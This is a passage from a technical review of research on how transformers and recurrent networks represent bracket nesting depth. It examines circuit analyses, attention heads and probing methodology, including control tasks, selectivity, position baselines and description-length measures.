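where b is the score of the sink. The weight is 0.7 percent if s is 5 below b and 99.3 percent if s is 5 above it. Channel 1249 supplies the query, so it controls the score. In a flat list the score is far below the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list it is far above the sink, and the head's output leads the model to predict `]]`.

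Gao and colleagues draw this circuit with 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the drawing is simplified. The six channels they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components they left out add another 1,217. To simplify the circuit, they removed the layer between the two heads, which adds a signal to channel 1249 very similar to the first head's, and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. To check that the layer's signal was redundant, they replaced it in the full model with a rescaled copy of the first head's output, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token. Deleting the signal raised the loss by 0.004, so the copy replaced most, but not all, of its effect.

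The circuit's detector responds only to opening brackets, so channel 1249 tracks the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens, rather than depth or depth divided by length. Closing brackets affect it only by making the context longer. In `[[1], [2], [3`, for example, the depth is 2, but there are four opening brackets. On ordinary lists, the average is still a good enough substitute for depth. Gao and colleagues report that the circuit's signal takes three distinct values, for tokens outside any list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A probe trained on such examples would probably predict depth from the signal very accurately.

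The substitute should fail when a list is long. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.20 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, while one opening bracket gives 0.10 after 10 tokens. Any threshold that separates flat from nested lists at 10 tokens will therefore misclassify the 40-token nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full model, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors followed the falling value in channel 1249. They also predicted that extra opening brackets earlier in the file would make a flat list look nested. When they put unmatched brackets in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

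Ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights are not sparse, also failed on long lists. This suggests that they rely on a similar average, although they could fail for other reasons.

The comment trick works because a uniform average includes everything in the context, even text unrelated to the current list. Bhattamishra and colleagues had already studied this weakness by adding a symbol to Dyck-1 that resets the depth to zero. A single layer cannot implement the reset, because the weights it gives to earlier brackets do not depend on whether a reset came after them. At the trained lengths, their one-layer transformers got at most 56 percent of strings right, and their two-layer transformers got all of them right.

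### Attention heads in a network trained on depth

Jiang examined the attention heads of the four-layer transformer that had learned to output the exact depth. Each layer has four heads, and the network learns a separate vector for every position. After training it on Dyck-2 strings with 40 brackets, Jiang measured how much of each first-layer head's attention fell on brackets that were still open. A head that specialised in finding open brackets would score higher than the others, but the four scores, averaged over four training runs, were all 0.221 or 0.222.

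Jiang describes all four heads as averaging the prefix almost uniformly, with some preference for recent tokens, and concludes that the feed-forward block then extracts the depth. For a perfectly uniform head, the score at token t would be d/t, because d of the t tokens are open brackets and each has a weight of 1/t. Equal scores would show only that the heads behave alike, so the claim that their attention is nearly uniform depends on Jiang's description of the attention patterns. Jiang also tried two other ways of supplying position, ALiBi and RoPE. The heads' scores then varied more, from 0.185 to 0.223, but again no head specialised in open brackets.

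Unlike the Python circuit, this network recovers the exact depth. After the first layer, a linear probe can already read the depth almost perfectly, and a probe with a hidden layer did less than one percentage point better. The feed-forward block could recover the depth much as in the construction with one unit per position, since the position vectors indicate how many tokens the average covers. However, Jiang did not trace the calculation inside the block.

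The procedure does not extend to longer strings. At 120 brackets, three times the training length, the transformer gave the correct depth at only 37 percent of tokens, compared with 62 percent for an LSTM. Training had not adjusted any position vectors beyond the fortieth, which would explain some of the errors. However, transformers that used ALiBi or RoPE, which do not need a learned vector for each position, still did worse than the recurrent networks, so the untrained vectors cannot be the whole explanation.

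## The evidence that small transformers carry stack depth

Jiang's transformer had learned to output the depth, but a probe can reveal more when the model was not trained to do so. Tiwari and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the legal next symbols, then probed them for depth. In the languages they chose, the correct prediction depends only on whether each depth is zero, so a network that also distinguished depth 3 from depth 4 would represent more than its task requires.

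### The networks and their training

Tiwari and colleagues presented the work in 2025 as a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They used four counter languages, which can be recognized with only one counter per bracket type: Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Their transformer has one layer with four attention heads.

Singh later used the same architecture, with 64 hidden units in the feed-forward block and a learned vector for each position. With 64 numbers per token, the layer has only about 25,000 weights. Singh used 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets, a fifth of them for validation. By the 25th pass through the data, the networks for Shuffle-2 to Shuffle-8 correctly predicted every legal set in the validation strings.

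Because there is only one layer, its hidden states go straight to the output layer. The output layer uses a weighted sum of the hidden state to predict whether `)` is legal, and so whether any round bracket is open. In a perfectly trained network, the output layer is therefore already a linear probe for whether the depth is zero, which guarantees that part of the probing result in advance. The experiment can still show whether a probe can also tell the higher depths apart.

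### Probes with one to six layers

Tiwari and colleagues used a separate stack for each bracket type, which gave them 13 stacks to probe across the four languages. Their probes ranged from linear models to six-layer networks, so the largest had more layers than the transformer it probed.

A deep probe can compute stack depth even if the transformer did not. If a hidden state contained only the token's position and the ratio of depth to length, a probe with several layers could learn to multiply the two to get the depth. A linear probe cannot multiply its inputs together, so its success is better evidence that the transformer computed the depth.

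Tiwari and colleagues also trained control probes on arbitrary labels. Selectivity is the stack-depth probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, and Singh restates four of the selectivity values Tiwari and colleagues found for linear probes.

| Language | Selectivity | Highest possible control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Shuffle-2, first stack | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| Shuffle-4, first stack | 83.6% | 16.4% |
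| Shuffle-6, second stack | 85.8% | 14.2% |

The last column follows because no probe can be more than 100 percent accurate. Each selectivity is also a lower limit on the real probe's accuracy. The linear probe for Shuffle-6 must have been at least 85.8 percent accurate, but the lower limit for Dyck-1 is only 48.8 percent.

### Why the scores rise with the number of bracket types

Depth is easier to read in Shuffle-6 than in Dyck-1, even though the same 64 numbers have to represent six depths instead of one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each stack changes less often. In Dyck-1 the depth changes at every token, while in Shuffle-6 a given stack changes at about one token in six.

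It isn't obvious why slower changes in depth would help. A probe reads one hidden state at a time, so it cannot use the fact that the previous token had the same depth. Slower changes might make the depth easier for the transformer to compute, but for an attention head that averages over the string, depths 1 and 2 differ by only 1/t at token t, however rarely the depth changes.

Another possible reason is that each stack stays shallower when there are more of them. Suzgun and colleagues, who introduced the Shuffle languages to research on neural networks, generated properly nested Dyck-k strings instead of interleaving strings. They chose each pair's type at random, then labelled the strings with the legal next symbols for Shuffle-k. Bhattamishra and colleagues did the same, and Tiwari and colleagues followed their set-up. Such training data never includes a string like `([)]`, although that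 string belongs to Shuffle-2.

With this recipe, each open bracket is equally likely to be any of the k types. When four brackets are open in a Shuffle-6 string, the chance that none of them is round is (5/6)⁴, or 48 percent. The next table extends this calculation to whole strings of 24 brackets, about the middle of the length range, with every nesting pattern equally likely.

| Language | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more | Accuracy from "zero or not" alone |
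|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 11% | 24% | 25% | 41% | 35% |
| Shuffle-2 | 32% | 36% | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| Shuffle-4 | 56% | 32% | 9% | 2% | 88% |
| Shuffle-6 | 68% | 26% | 5% | 1% | 94% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that detects only whether the depth is zero and, when it isn't, always predicts the most common nonzero depth. For Shuffle-6, this probe predicts only 0 or 1 and is right for 94 percent of tokens. On the longest strings in the dataset, which have 50 brackets, it would still be right for 87 percent.

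These figures rise with the number of bracket types, much as the selectivities do. A linear probe can always tell whether the depth is zero in a perfectly trained network, so the Shuffle-6 result could arise even if the network did not distinguish the higher depths. Dyck-1 is a harder test, because knowing only whether the depth is zero gives an accuracy of just 35 percent. If the probe can also tell whether the token's position is odd or even, the accuracy rises to 59 percent, which is above the minimum of 48.8 percent implied by the selectivity. The real probes may have done much better than these minimums, and the grammar that generated the strings does not make all nesting patterns equally likely. The networks may therefore carry the exact depth, but these four selectivities do not establish it.

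Subtracting the control accuracy does not correct for uneven labels here. Control accuracy on Shuffle-6 was at most 14.2 percent, and a probe that always answered 0 would probably score far higher.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a stack that changes rarely also has little chance to grow. If six types share 48 brackets equally, each type has eight, so its stack can't be deeper than 4. Suzgun and colleagues also removed duplicate strings, which adds to the difference. There are only 8 Dyck-1 strings with two to six brackets, but 1,158 with six types, so a large set of distinct Dyck-1 strings has to contain more long ones.

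Counting how often each depth occurs and measuring the probe's accuracy at each depth would do much to settle the question. If the probe is clearly better at recognising depth 2 in Shuffle-6 than in Dyck-1, uneven labels cannot be the only cause. Researchers could also insert filler symbols into Dyck-1 strings, so that the depth takes the same values but changes at only one token in six. If infrequent changes help the probe, its accuracy should rise. Because the filler would also lengthen the strings, the comparison would need another set of equally long strings in which the depth changes as often as in the originals.

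### A check on a compiled transformer

Tiwari and colleagues also tested their method on a transformer whose workings they knew. They produced it with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to what attention and feed-forward blocks can do. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so anyone with the program knows what the network computes and where it stores the result.

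The program for this check tracks depth in a variable named `balance`. The probes could read depth from the compiled network, which shows that they can find depth in a network known to compute it. A failure would have pointed to a mistake in the procedure, such as pairing each hidden state with the depth at the next token or saving the wrong layer's output.

This result does not show that probes would fail on a network that does not compute depth. To test that, the researchers would have needed a compiled network without a depth variable. For example, a program could count opening and closing brackets separately and never subtract one count from the other. If the network stored those counts as the numbers o and c, a linear probe could give them weights of 1 and −1 and output o − c, which is the depth. The probe would score perfectly even though it did the subtraction itself.

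A compiled network is also much easier to probe than a trained one. Tracr keeps its variables apart, whereas training can spread a quantity over many entries of the hidden state and mix it with others. Good probe scores on both networks therefore don't imply that they calculate depth in the same way or store it in the same form.

### From accuracy to "stack-like representations"

The argument in Tiwari and colleagues' paper has several steps, which do not all have the same support.

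| Claim | Basis | Position of Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probes predict depth accurately on new strings | Measured | Claimed |
| Control probes do much worse | Measured | Claimed |
| The hidden states contain the depth | Inferred from the two accuracies | Claimed |
| The networks learn stack-like representations | Inferred, by describing each counter as a stack | Claimed |
| The networks use these representations to make predictions | Not tested | Disclaimed |

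It is reasonable to infer from the probe's accuracy that depth is present if "depth" means something a probe can estimate from the hidden state. The probe would also have to be accurate at the less common depths to show that the exact depth is present. Showing that the networks *learned* it would require comparing them with untrained networks.

Tiwari and colleagues use the word "stack" because they describe each counter in the languages as a stack that holds only one kind of symbol. Such a stack is equivalent to a counter, and none of the probes tested for the order of open brackets of different types. The term "counter-like representations" would describe the same results and be less likely to be misunderstood.

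Tiwari and colleagues make no claim about causation, but they write in their abstract that the work "helps in circuit discovery". Finding a circuit requires causal evidence, which probing does not provide. Probes can suggest where to look for a circuit, but a one-layer network has few places to look. Singh and Sharma and colleagues later tested causation by changing what such networks compute and measuring the effect on their predictions.

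### Earlier probes of recurrent networks

Researchers had probed models trained on formal languages before Tiwari and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to do so. In 2017, Hupkes and colleagues applied diagnostic classifiers to models trained on arithmetic expressions. Those classifiers are probes, and arithmetic expressions are a formal language. Bhattamishra and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Michalenko and colleagues, who linearly decoded finite automata from recurrent networks trained to recognise languages.

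In an even closer precedent, *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) probed an LSTM trained on Dyck-2 for stack depth itself. Their probe had one hidden layer of 32 units and took the LSTM's cell state, its running memory, as input. They counted a string as correct only if the probe gave the right depth at every token, and the probe got 100 percent of the validation strings right. This measure is demanding, because a probe that was right for 98 percent of tokens, with errors scattered at random, would get only about 36 percent of 50-token strings entirely right. In a separate experiment, they trained the LSTM to report the contents of its stack.

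That result is less surprising than a similar one would be for a transformer, because an LSTM has to carry forward whatever it will need later. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on the same languages but probed only the LSTMs. They reported no control task, and their probe was nonlinear, so the probe could have done some of the calculation itself.

Researchers had also found depth in networks without training a probe. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell state of an eight-unit LSTM while it read Shuffle-6 strings. Six of the units rose and fell with the depths of the six bracket types, each acting as a separate counter. The team also trained a single-unit LSTM on Dyck-1, and its value went up at every opening bracket and down at every closing one. The depth was visible in the unit itself, so a trained classifier could not have computed it instead.

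For transformers, the nearest equivalent is the depth-to-length ratio that Bhattamishra and colleagues found in the attention output of their Shuffle-2 network. In a network trained on Shuffle-4, they found four entries that followed the ratios of the four bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues added a systematic set of probes, with controls, trained to predict the depths themselves in transformers trained on these counter languages.

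## What a probe's accuracy must be compared with

A probe can predict stack depth well even if the model doesn't count brackets. One depth may be very common, the token's position may be enough to predict the depth, or the probe may calculate the depth itself. Researchers can measure the accuracy that each of these would produce alone and check whether the real probe does better.

### Thirty tokens

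Only five Dyck-1 strings have six brackets, so we can count every case by hand. The table gives the depth at each position, followed by the best guess of the depth from position alone.

| String | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((()))` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `(()())` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `(())()` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `()(())` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `()()()` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
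| Best guess | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 30 tokens, 9 are at depth 0, 14 at depth 1, 6 at depth 2 and 1 at depth 3. A probe that always predicts depth 1 is therefore right for 14 of them, or 47 percent. This base rate is a better comparison for a probe's accuracy than the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four depths.

The position rule gets 25 of 30 tokens right, or 83 percent, without using the brackets. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that the rule ignores them either, since the rule averages 64 percent across the four depths, compared with 25 percent for a constant guess.

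A probe can easily use this rule, because the input vectors of networks like those that Tiwari and colleagues probed contain the position. The vectors also contain the current symbol, and the two together are enough to get 28 of the 30 tokens right, or 93 percent. Both errors are in `((()))`. A linear probe can reach this score by giving depth 1 a high score at odd positions and, at even positions, favouring depth 2 for an opening bracket and depth 0 for a closing one. It would score 93 percent even on vectors that the transformer has not yet processed.

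These shortcuts are weaker in longer strings but do not disappear. The next table assumes that all strings of the given length are equally likely.

| What the rule knows | 6 brackets | 24 brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 25% |
| Current symbol | 60% | 26% |
| Whether the position is odd or even | 77% | 48% |
| Exact position | 83% | 57% |
| Exact position and current symbol | 93% | 61% |

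Mixing strings of different lengths also weakens the position rule, because position no longer shows how close the end is. Adding the three shorter strings `()`, `()()` and `(())` to the five above lowers the rule's accuracy from 83 to 80 percent. In any mixture, though, depth is still odd at odd positions and even at even ones, so position rules out about half of the possible depths. This pattern doesn't hold for the depth of a single bracket type in Shuffle-k, which stays the same while other types open and close.

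When a probe beats one of these rules by only a little, the size of the dataset matters. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests collecting enough data to keep the likely error below half the gap between two scores. In one of the paper's examples, a linear probe on vectors with 4,096 entries needs about 40,000 independent examples to keep the error within five percentage points. Bracket strings are easy to generate, but the tokens of one string are not independent, so 40,000 tokens from 1,000 strings would not be enough.

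### Control tasks and selectivity

Position and base rate are properties of the data, but a probe's accuracy may also depend on the probe itself. A flexible probe might learn almost any labelling, whatever the hidden states contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this.

They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as a singular noun or a past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to recognise the word from its hidden state and memorise the word's tag. It can do this only for words in its training data, and has to guess the tags of all other words.

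Hewitt and Liang measured the selectivity of probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

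The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Making the hidden layer very small reliably raised selectivity, but dropout, a common way of limiting a probe by switching off random units during training, did not.

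Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6 percent accuracy, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there rely more on each word's usual tag.

This control task doesn't work when there are only two symbols. Suppose we randomly assign depth 2 to every `(` and depth 0 to every `)`. A probe can learn these labels just by telling the two symbols apart, which is easy because the symbol's vector is part of the hidden state. Even a very weak probe would score 100 percent on the control task, so a perfect depth probe would have a selectivity of zero. The task is hardly more difficult with the twelve symbols of Shuffle-6.

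*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a related problem with random labels for words. Its method trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a high score on random tags is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should learn the tags equally well from any hidden states, but it needs the hidden states to identify the word.

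Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to other properties. Stack depth depends on all the brackets so far, so a closer-matched control task would assign a random label to each distinct prefix. The control score would then measure how much a probe gains by memorising prefixes that occur in both the training and test data.

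### Random labels for depth

Studies of depth have used a simpler control. Tiwari and colleagues kept the hidden states and randomised the depths. Singh describes the procedure as training the control probe on randomly altered labels, then scoring it on the original validation labels.

If we shuffle the 30 depths in our example among all the tokens, the hidden states no longer contain any information about the labels. On new strings, a control probe can then do no better than always predict the most common depth, which scores 47 percent. The position rule, which scores 83 percent, would have a selectivity of 37 points, and the rule that uses both position and symbol would have a selectivity of 47 points. If we instead draw the random labels evenly from the four depths, the control should average about 25 percent, which raises the position rule's selectivity to 58 points. The control for Shuffle-6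 in Tiwari and colleagues' study scored at most 14.2 percent, which looks more like this second kind of control.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. Our position rule shows that whether this inference holds depends on the control. Random labels test whether a probe has memorised its training data, but the position rule doesn't need to memorise anything.

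The control score also limits how high selectivity can go. A perfect probe gets 53 points if the control scores 47 percent, and 86 points if the control scores 14 percent, so comparing selectivities between languages can be misleading. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes for geographical facts, shuffles the labels ten times and also reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes:

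1 − (probe error / control error).

This measure is 1 for a perfect probe, regardless of the control's score. For the position rule, it is 1 − 16.7/53.3, or 0.69. The measure puts different languages on the same scale, but it does not reveal the shortcut.

Shuffled labels control for position only if they remain as predictable from position as the real ones. Jiang therefore shuffled whole strings of depths. Each token received the depth found at the same position in another string, so a control probe could still learn which depths are common at each position. On Dyck-2, the control probes' accuracy, averaged over ten shuffles and three trained networks, was between 24.15 and 24.32 percent at every layer. Predicting depth from position alone gives 24.23 percent, so the control probes learned only which depths are common at each position. The real probes reached 100 percent, and neither position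 nor uneven labels can explain the difference of 76 points.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for a different task. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they used information besides position.

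If we shuffled the labels of our 30 tokens within each position, the position rule would score 83 percent on both real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. A perfect probe would have a selectivity of 17 points. The rule that also uses the current symbol would still have a selectivity of 10 points, because the shuffle breaks the link between a token's symbol and its depth. Shuffling only among tokens that share both a position and a symbol would remove this advantage too.

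### What the output layer already guarantees

The output layer of a perfectly trained Dyck-1 network is already a linear probe for whether the depth is zero, so a new probe on the same hidden states can use the same weights.

A probe given only whether the depth is zero would predict 0 or 1 and get 23 of our 30 tokens right, or 77 percent. If it were also given the position, it would get 29 right, or 97 percent, missing only the single token at depth 3. Strings this short therefore leave almost no room to show that the network distinguishes the higher depths. There is more room with 24 brackets, where the same two pieces of information give 64 percent.

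In other languages, a network's predictions may reveal more about the depth. In Dyck-(k,2), where the depth cannot exceed 2, closing brackets are illegal at depth 0 and opening brackets are illegal at depth 2. If both kinds are legal, the depth must be 1. A perfect network's predictions therefore reveal the exact depth, so finding it with a probe on the last layer would tell us nothing new.

One way to allow for this is to report accuracy only on tokens where the depth is above zero. Our example has 21 such tokens, and a constant guess of 1 is right for 14 of them, or 67 percent. The position rule still gets 20 right, so the control for position is still needed. The output layer does not read the hidden states of earlier layers directly, so it guarantees nothing about them.

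### Before the first layer and before training

A researcher can measure the effect of the current symbol and its position by training a probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. Any improvement at later layers must come from the network's processing. This baseline can be high for words as well. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) predicted parts of speech with 93.7 percent accuracy from ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, and with 97.5 percent from the next layer.

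Jiang's experiments on Python code show why a final score means little without such a baseline. Probes at what Jiang calls the input layer correctly predicted the number of open brackets for 85.9 percent of tokens in Pythia-160M and 81.6 percent in Mamba-130M. Jiang attributes this to the uneven labels. Elsewhere Jiang uses "input layer" for the state after the first block, so the probes may have had some context. Either way, a score of 90 percent at a later layer would be a small improvement.

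Jiang therefore compares how early in its layers each model gets within one percentage point of its own best score. Pythia does so 55 percent of the way through, and Mamba 83 percent. This comparison is less sensitive to the common labels, which raise the score at every layer.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one answers a different question, which is whether training is responsible for the probe's success. This comparison is especially important for depth, because a transformer with random weights can already do much of the work. At the start of training, the weights that produce queries and keys are usually small, so all attention scores are close to zero and each head takes a nearly uniform average. Let v₁ and v₂ be the head's random value vectors for an opening and a closing bracket. After t tokens, of which (t + d)/2 are opening brackets and (t − d)/2 are closing ones,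 the average is

(v₁ + v₂)/2 + (d/2t)(v₁ − v₂).

Position vectors add a term that depends only on the position t. The ratio of depth to length therefore appears along the direction v₁ − v₂, whatever the random numbers are.

A linear classifier can turn this ratio into the exact depth if it can also read 1/t from the hidden state. With 50 positions and random position vectors of 64 numbers, some weighted sum of the entries gives 1/t at every position. Let the score for depth c be

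c·(d/t) − (c²/2)·(1/t) = (c·d − c²/2)/t.

This is the earlier rule for picking the depth nearest to a value, here d, with every score divided by t. The score for c = d is therefore always the highest. The two prefixes below both have a ratio of 1/3, but the classifier distinguishes their depths.

| Depth c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for `(()` | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.33 |
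| Score for `((()()()(` | 0 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A linear probe cannot multiply the ratio by the position, but a classifier does not need to, because it only has to rank the depths. Its success is weaker evidence than it might seem that the transformer computed the exact depth. Ridge regression cannot use this method because it has to output the depth as a number. In practice, the rest of the hidden state may interfere, and the winning margin of 1/(2t) becomes very small in long strings. Whether an untrained network would score highly needs to be measured. Theorists have shown more generally that wide random layers can make many properties linearly readable.

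One of Jiang's results suggests that a transformer needs very little training before a probe can read depth from it. Jiang trained probes at several points during the training of one transformer on Dyck-2, and probe accuracy was already almost perfect at the first point, after 195 steps. With batches of 128, the transformer had by then seen about half of its 50,000 training strings once, and the full training run made 30 passes through them. The transformer may have learned quickly, or depth may have been readable from the beginning. Probing the transformer before training would distinguish these possibilities.

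In their study of parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe labelled 96.3 percent of words correctly from this network's output and 96.6 percent from ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have made almost no difference. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo, and they take this gap as evidence that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising words.

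If a probe predicts depth as accurately from an untrained transformer's hidden states as from a trained one's, the hidden states of both contain the depth. But the probe's accuracy would then come from the architecture and the input, so it could not support the claim that the network learned to represent depth.

### Simple probes or powerful ones

Many researchers prefer linear probes because a linear probe can compute less for itself. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probes in common use were larger than they needed to be. In one example of how a larger probe can mislead, their probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the larger probe combined two clues, that the word is a name and that it ends in "s".

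A simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Adding a hidden layer to the depth probe made almost no difference in Jiang's transformer, but it raised accuracy by about six points at the first layer of the Mamba network, so a linear probe could not yet read some of the depth information there. Hewitt and Liang found a similar gap when probes had to identify the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. The simpler probe was right for 89.0 percent of words and a larger one for 92.3 percent. However, the larger probe also scored 93.0 percent on the control task, so it is hard to tell whether the extra accuracy came from ELMo.

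#### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

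H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state. For the depths of our 30 tokens, it is 1.66 bits. Knowing a token's position reduces this to 0.44 bits on average, so position supplies 1.22 bits of information about depth.

No one can compute H(T | R) exactly for a real network, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss is never below it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a higher bound. On this view, a probe can only predict new labels from information in the hidden states, so it makes no sense to ask whether the states encode the property or the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, which they regard as part of knowing a language.

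As they note, their argument implies that the hidden states of a model such as BERT, a transformer trained on text, cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence alone. If every sentence produces different hidden states, the hidden states also contain no less. Similarly, any transformer that gives each prefix of a bracket string its own hidden state would contain full information about depth, even with random weights, because a sufficiently powerful probe could identify the prefix and count the brackets. This condition fails for the networks without position vectors that gave every token in `(((` the same hidden state. But where it holds, mutual information cannot distinguish a network that computes depth from one that only preserves its input.

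Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to define how easily a probe can extract a property, but they do not attempt a definition themselves. They propose replacing the control task with a control function, which removes some information from the hidden state before probing. In their experiments, the function replaces each of BERT's hidden states with a fixed vector for the word. The difference between how much information the hidden state and the fixed vector contain about the property shows how much the context adds. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates of information than fastText, a common set of word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent.

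Several differences for parts of speech were negative, although in theory removing information can never increase the estimate. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which made BERT's hidden states harder to learn from than fixed vectors. So even with their approach, the results depend on how easily the probe can learn.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a probe's loss as

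loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss can be lower because the hidden states contain more information or because the probe is better at using it. This matters when we compare two networks, since the one with the lower loss may not contain more information. It does not show that a probe can succeed without information, because KL is never negative and a loss near zero therefore requires I(T; R) to be close to H(T).

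Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions have very similar errors if the randomisation is perfect, but their experiments support this less strongly than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.09 to 0.16. They consider this good agreement because accuracy and loss, two common ways of scoring the same control, correlated about as weakly. A researcher choosing a probe could still reach different conclusions with each measure.

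#### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov try to measure what mutual information leaves out. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe can shorten the message by predicting the labels, but Bob needs the probe too. The description length is the total number of bits needed to convey both the probe and the labels.

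The online code is one way to calculate the description length without sending the probe. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any predictions, using log₂K bits for each label if there are K possible labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, which takes −log₂p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block is 0.1 percent of the data. If two probes end up equally accurate, the one that needed fewer examples to get there gives a shorter code.

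The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, and training removes hidden units that add more bits than they save in encoding the labels.

Voita and Titov used these codes to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

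| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the description length was much longer for the random tags. The probe for the real tags was also smaller: at layer 1, training kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the sizes, but description length was shorter for the real tags at every size.

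Description length distinguishes trained from untrained networks less clearly. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones.

| Task and measure | Word vectors | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Parts of speech, code (thousands of bits) | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Grammatical relations, accuracy | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
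| Grammatical relations, code (thousands of bits) | 158 | 103 | 80 |

The trained layer has the shortest code for both tasks. But the random layer's saving over word vectors is 77 percent as large as the trained layer's for parts of speech, and 71 percent as large for grammatical relations. Much of the benefit of context comes from mixing information between words, which even random weights can do.

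For stack depth, description length would penalise a large probe that has to compute the depth, but not one that relies on position, because the position rule is simple and quick to learn. In our 30-token example, the depths take about 50 bits to send if Bob knows only how common each one is, and about 13 if he also knows the positions, not counting the bits needed to send the rule. A short code for depth therefore has to be compared with the code obtained from position and the current symbol alone.

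## Depth, a counter or a stack

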